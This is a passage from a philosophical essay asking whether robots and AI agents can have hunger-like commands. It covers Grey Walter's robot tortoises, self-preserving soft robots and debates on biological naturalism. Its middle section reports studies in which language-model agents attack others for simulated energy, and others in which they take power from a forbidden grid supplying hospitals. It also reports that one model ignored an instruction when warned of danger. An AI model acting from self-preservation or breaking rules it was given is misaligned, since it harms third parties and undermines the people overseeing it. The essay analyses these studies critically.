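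If anything in the agent means "drink", it has to lie between the internal state and the movements. The network's output is one candidate, but it is closer to a decision than to an urge. In Yoshida and Man's agents, the network takes in the energy level and the surroundings and outputs a probability for each action. These probabilities change as the agent moves about, so the most probable action may be to go left, then right, and then to take the food. A thirsty walker, by contrast, has the same urge to drink all the way to the river, and still has it after deciding to wait.

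In older models of homeostasis, a deficit directly triggered a response such as "go eat", which is something like an urge. Keramati and Gutkin object that this doesn't tell the animal how to find food in a complicated world. Imperativists would not see that as a fault, because they think the body's commands leave the person to decide how to carry them out.

A design by Dulberg and colleagues, which Yoshida and colleagues describe, comes closer to combining the two. It has a separate learner for each need, and the learners compete to choose the agent's next action. The thirst learner would still favour water while the hunger learner was winning, much as thirst keeps its weight in Martínez's model when hunger outweighs it. But the thirst learner still contributes a preference among movements at each moment.

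In an ordinary network, a signal for "drink" would have to be a pattern of activity in the middle layers that appears when the agent is short of water, wherever it is. Researchers could produce that pattern artificially in an agent that isn't thirsty and see whether it heads for water from any starting point. They would also have to rule out that the pattern is just the network's record of the water deficit. For instance, they could give the agent a second way to use that information, such as sweating less. If the pattern changed the sweating as well as the search for water, it would look more like a report of the deficit than a command to drink.

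## Robots and software agents with needs: are they like hungry animals?

When a simulated rat "dies", the program stops giving it turns because a programmer decided that it should. A robot's battery can really run out. This seems to make some robots more like hungry animals than the simulated rats are, but it depends on which features of hunger matter. Four questions separate them:

- Does one signal have many causes but call for one act, as an itch does?
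- Can the system weigh the signal against other aims, and act against it while it persists?
- Does the system itself fail if the quantity behind the signal strays too far?
- Does the system feel anything?

On a functional view of commands, a signal is a command because of the job it does. A signal that calls for one act, and that the system can weigh and override, would then be a command whether or not anyone feels it. Martínez and Klein don't mention feeling in their signalling test either. The people who built these machines did not ask all four questions, so the answers for each machine are inferences from its design.

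### A tortoise with a flat battery

In December 1949, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed the press two robot "tortoises" called Elmer and Elsie. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Owen Holland (2003) used Walter's unpublished notes and photographs to work out how the robots behaved.

Each tortoise had a light-sensitive cell, two vacuum tubes that amplified the cell's signal, and separate motors for driving and steering. In the dark, it wandered in loops while the cell scanned the room. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, so the tortoise drove towards the light. A very bright light started the steering motor again, and the tortoise veered away. If the shell hit something, a switch closed, and the tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was free.

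Walter put a battery charger in a hutch with a 20-watt lamp. When the tortoise's battery was full, the lamp was bright enough to repel it. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's tubes amplified the signal less, so the lamp stopped repelling it and it could drive into the hutch. The charger was supposed to hold it there until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again.

Holland found no record that this whole cycle ever worked. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would run out of power while looking for light or struggling with obstacles. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and nobody fitted a charger in the replacement.

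The tortoise has no separate signal for a low battery. The low charge acts directly on the amplifiers and changes how the tortoise responds to a lamp. This is a little like the attraction theory of hunger, except that the lamp stops being repellent rather than becoming more appealing. If the tortoise is under any command, it is closer to "Don't turn away from bright lights!" than to "Recharge!", because a low battery doesn't send it off to look for a charger, and a desk lamp of the same brightness would attract it just as well as the hutch.

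Many things can drain the tortoise's battery, such as a long run or a struggle with a chair, but the effect on the tortoise is always the same. Its state therefore has a single immediate cause, the drained battery, as well as a single effect. Like the urge to urinate, the state can be understood equally well as a report or a command.

The tortoise can act to correct a low battery, but it can't weigh that need against an obstacle. While something is pressing on the shell, the amplifiers don't respond to light, so the tortoise will deal with a chair it has bumped into before it goes into the hutch, even if its battery is almost flat. In Martínez's model of urges, by contrast, hunger can grow until it outweighs whatever had priority over it.

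A robot tortoise stops working when its battery is flat, but a new battery makes it as good as before, whereas food can't do that for an animal that has starved. Hardly anyone would suggest that a robot with two vacuum tubes feels hunger.

The more recent *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that does have a separate "motivational signal", which depends on its battery level and on how long its mission has lasted. As the shortage grows, the signal penalises wasteful behaviour more heavily. It also changes how the agent learns and makes decisions.

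This is more like a command, because low power and lack of time are different problems that both call for the machine to stop wasting resources. A large enough benefit could presumably outweigh the penalty, too. But only power is a need of the machine, because a flat battery stops it from working. A missed deadline matters only to the people who sent it out.

### Robots that could get hurt

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose building robots that have more to lose. They point out that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should aim to preserve itself, as living things do.

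*Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes Man and Damasio's explanation that "today's robots lack feelings" because nobody has designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. Man and Damasio suggest building new robots from soft materials, and they cite work on self-repairing materials and on electronic skin that detects damage in several places. The need variable would be the condition of the robot's own body. *Artificial Life, Feeling Machines, and the Text of Deconstruction* (2023) observes that engineers don't traditionally set out to make machines vulnerable.

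Such a robot could easily have a signal like pain. Cuts, punctures and burns might all raise the same damage signal, and the robot might respond by pulling away. Its designers would determine whether it could weigh this signal against another aim, such as rescuing someone from a fire. If it pulled away too late, the damage would make it fail, and replacing the battery would not repair it.

Man and Damasio write cautiously that the robots would "exhibit equivalents to feeling", and that a process resembling homeostasis might provide something "akin to" the feelings of living things. An equivalent could function like a feeling without being felt, so a robot that met their description would not settle whether machines can feel.

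Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of the idea in software. They trained a neural network to recognise images such as handwritten digits, and made its learning rate (how much it changes after each example) depend on the digits it "ingested". Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At intervals, for instance every 100 digits, the network could ingest the current digit or skip it. It chose by simulating how accurate it would be on recent examples with the new rate and with the old one. The researchers compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs to drink one or the other to regulate their alertness.

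They then kept swapping the labels of two digits, so that a picture of a zero might count as a nine. Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network. With a swap every 100 digits, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve.

Man and colleagues complain that earlier systems only kept "certain arbitrary values" within a range, and that designers called these values "homeostatic" although the systems had nothing at stake. Such values only represent needs. They say that in their own network, a bad learning rate harms the judgements used to set that rate.

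This is an improvement, but the network is less vulnerable in the published pseudocode than it sounds. The learning rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, not the digit it is shown. A wrong prediction can still limit which change is available, but the effect always matches the prediction.

The researchers also write that the object of the game "is simply to keep playing the game". But the network keeps running however badly it learns, so it can't be out of the game. Walter's tortoise arguably meets their standard better, because its falling battery changes its own circuits and eventually stops it. The network also doesn't have to balance its need against anything else, because it needs a good learning rate to be accurate, and accuracy is its task.

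### Telling a language model that it is running out of energy

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also control a creature in a simulated world. At each step, the simulator sends the model a description of the creature's situation and carries out the action the model outputs.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put such agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of an agent's energy, staying put used 1, and reproducing used 150. A food source provided 50. Agents could share energy or kill each other for it, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The researchers did not explicitly tell the agents to survive. Each agent received its energy level as a line of text, such as "Current Energy: 343".

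In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food on the grid. The researchers ran the trials with their usual instructions and again with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, usual instructions | Trials with an attack, "game" sentence added | Trials with sharing, usual instructions |
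|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami describe this as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They think the models learned these instincts from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. But judging by the percentages, they seem to have run only six trials for each model and set of instructions. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

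The results still help us judge whether the energy number is a command. It seems to be a report of a fact, and the model's answer depends on everything else in the text. Some models responded to the same low number by attacking, some by sharing and some by doing neither. Even for a single model, one sentence about a game may have changed the response.

An agent can easily act against such a number, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it gave energy away. But this doesn't show that it overrode an urge, any more than staying in bed after hearing rain shows that someone overcame an urge to bring in the washing.

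Another experiment put a report in conflict with an actual command. The researchers told the agents to go north and collect treasure. In some trials, they added that the agents would have to cross a poisoned area that would soon kill any agent stepping on it. GPT-4o went for the treasure in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went for it.

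GPT-4o usually acted on the warning, which was a report, rather than the instruction, which was a command. Klein thinks bodily feelings work better as commands because people can too easily ignore mere information. Text is only loosely comparable to bodily feelings, but GPT-4o's behavior shows that a system can give a lot of weight to information about danger without receiving it as an order.

The agents sometimes explained their behaviour in human terms, such as "I am forced to attack due to my low energy." This is poor evidence that they felt anything, because the researchers had asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings", and it is possible to describe hunger convincingly without feeling it. Masumori and Ikegami accept that the behaviour might come from "sophisticated pattern matching" rather than from real goals.

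### When the number and the need come apart

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) ran 570 simulations with 11 language models. In each simulation, four copies of one model had to survive for 13 turns while their power fell by one unit a turn. They could draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery. They could also take 10 units from a forbidden power grid, which, according to their instructions, supplied hospitals and homes.

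In the hardest version, all four agents could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the shared battery. In the easier versions, they had enough power from the start. Nearly half the models broke the rule substantially more often under pressure. But some used the forbidden grid heavily even when they didn't need any power, so low power can't explain their behavior.

The researchers then gave the agents an artificial form of guilt. A variable called "Cortisol" rose whenever an agent used the forbidden grid. Once it passed a threshold, the program added a description of the agent's state, in ordinary language, to the model's prompt. This variable and a similar one for satisfaction together cut use of the grid by up to 54 per cent. They also increased cooperation by more than 1,000 per cent, although there had been almost none before.

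Telling a model about its internal state can therefore greatly change what it does, but the variable affects the model only through the description. If the program described guilt when the variable was at zero, the model would presumably respond to the description in the same way. If Masumori and Ikegami's program had wrongly reported 343 units to an agent with 3, the agent would probably have carried on as usual until it died.

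Animals' signals can also fail to match their needs, as when a drug takes away hunger. The more important difference is that an animal doesn't usually have to work out what to do about hunger, whereas a language model has to interpret the number it reads.

*[Social] Allostasis* (2025) describes simulated animals that each have an energy level, which drives a state called "Hungry", and a level of social contact, which drives a state called "Lonely". These states combine with what is nearby to determine how strongly the animal tends to eat or to touch another animal, and it acts on the stronger tendency. If it acts on loneliness first, the hunger remains and can drive its behavior later. The animal doesn't need to interpret anything, so telling it that it is in a game couldn't change how it responds to low energy. This makes "Hungry" more like the command "Eat!" than a line of text is, even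 though the program is far simpler than a language model.

A language model also loses nothing when its character's energy number reaches zero. The simulator removes the character, but the model is unchanged and may be playing all the surviving characters. The model does depend on electricity, but the energy number is unrelated to how much electricity its computers are getting.

Evolution doesn't necessarily turn the number into a need of the model either. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can spend energy to produce offspring, which inherit their personality traits with small changes. Traits that help agents find food could spread. But only the agents' descriptions evolve, and the language model that reads them stays the same.

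The next table gives the answers that these designs suggest.

| Question | Walter's tortoise | Man and Damasio's proposed robot | Language model with an energy number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many causes, one act? | One cause and one effect | Possibly, as with pain | One number, many possible acts |
| Can it weigh and override the signal? | Obstacles always override it, without weighing | Depends on the design | It can weigh the number, but there may be no urge to override |
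| Does the system itself fail? | Yes, until it gets a new battery | Yes, perhaps for good | No, only its character does |
| Does it feel anything? | Almost certainly not | Disputed | Disputed |

None of the three clearly has a command that it can weigh and override. But engineers could easily build a robot that does, by combining a damage signal with a program that weighs the signal against other aims. On the functional view, that robot would be under a command in the same sense as a hungry animal, and engineers could build it without first solving the problem of consciousness.

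### Does feeling require life?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that any ordinary computer could feel hungry, however it behaved. His paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them are. Computational functionalists disagree, because they think that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of.

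Seth first argues that simulating something doesn't usually produce it. A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, and simulated digestion doesn't digest any food. *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth agrees that simulating a computation can actually perform that computation. They disagree about whether feeling hungry is more like adding or getting wet, and these examples can't settle that.

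Seth argues that functionalists need to prove that a simulated person can feel anything at all. He objects that they assume this if they suggest that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person or, in the same way, that an agent in a simulated world might feel its simulated hunger.

Functionalists have a more direct argument, associated with David Chalmers. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons, one by one, with silicon parts that did exactly the same job, the person would go on behaving as before. It would be strange if their feelings disappeared along the way, so feelings seem not to depend on what the brain is made of.

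Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, replies that no silicon part could do exactly the same job as a neuron. Some neurons seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. This is a good reply to the claim that every detail could stay the same, but it is less clear that every detail needs to. People lose neurons throughout their lives and still get thirsty, so an imperfect replacement might be good enough.

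Seth's positive argument starts with his view that the brain perceives the world by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guesses. He argues that the brain makes predictions about the inside of the body mainly to control the body rather than to find out about it. A prediction can then serve as a set point. If the brain predicts a normal temperature and the body is too cold, the brain can correct the error by warming the body instead of changing the prediction.

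Such a prediction has the form of a report but functions as a command, like a parent's "You will be in bed by eight." Seth thinks this helps to explain why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences present objects in space. But the explanation would apply equally to a robot that regulated its battery by predicting a full charge, so he needs a further step to exclude the robot.

That step is autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the boundary around them, whereas a computer doesn't make its own chips. Seth connects self-production to conscious experience through the free energy principle, a theory that living things stay alive by keeping their sensory signals close to what they predict. In his view, the predictions behind conscious experience are continuous with the processes that keep each cell alive.

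### Objections from both sides

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth that biology matters but thinks prediction is the wrong way to explain why. He argues that action is for getting things done, even if the animal never perceives the result. A male funnel-web spider can live in his den for decades and catch whatever passes, but to mate he has to go out and face all kinds of surprises. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never learn whether they timed it well.

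This is a strong objection to explaining all action by prediction, and also to treating every bodily urge as homeostatic. Denton included sexual arousal among the primordial emotions, but the male spider who leaves his den to mate already has everything there that homeostasis requires. A robot whose needs all had set points would lack any similar reason to leave.

Godfrey-Smith defends a version of biological naturalism. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, he argued in March 2026 that what a system does depends on what it is made of. He rejects the idea that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, while only one of them is conscious. He could therefore agree with functionalists that a perfect artificial brain would be conscious, but they would disagree about whether a computer could ever be one.

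In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner argues that biological naturalists face a dilemma. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, build robots with bodies, and make chips that run in continuous time, as brains do. If biological naturalists define life by features like these, machines may soon count as alive. They could keep choosing features that machines still lack, but then their definition would only track what engineers haven't built yet.

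He avoids the dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single kind of formal description fits everything that can feel pain. Engineers need a formal description to build a machine, so no machine could then be conscious by virtue of its design. But this definition has a serious drawback, because it also seems to rule out a general theory of what makes pain or thirst conscious. Seth, by contrast, wants to explain the features of experience by the features of living things.

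Autopoiesis is a better answer to Kleiner than most of the features on his list, because machines don't yet rebuild themselves from raw materials, though that could change too. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can set a convincing limit on what could be conscious.

Seth partly accepts this. He doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based, and he admits his case "may well be wrong". He also allows that robots with energy needs and bodies to keep intact could have real homeostasis, though not autopoiesis. So on his view, a robot with a battery has something in common with a hungry animal that a language model given an energy number lacks, but the robot still isn't alive.

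Man and Damasio's robot would be a good test of how much autopoiesis matters. Suppose its skin could heal, but the robot couldn't make new skin from anything it took in. Man and Damasio might say that it had an equivalent of pain, while Seth would expect it to feel nothing. Functionalists would want to know how its damage signal affected the rest of the system, regardless of what the skin was made of. Watching the robot pull its hand out of a fire wouldn't show who was right, since they would all expect it to do that.
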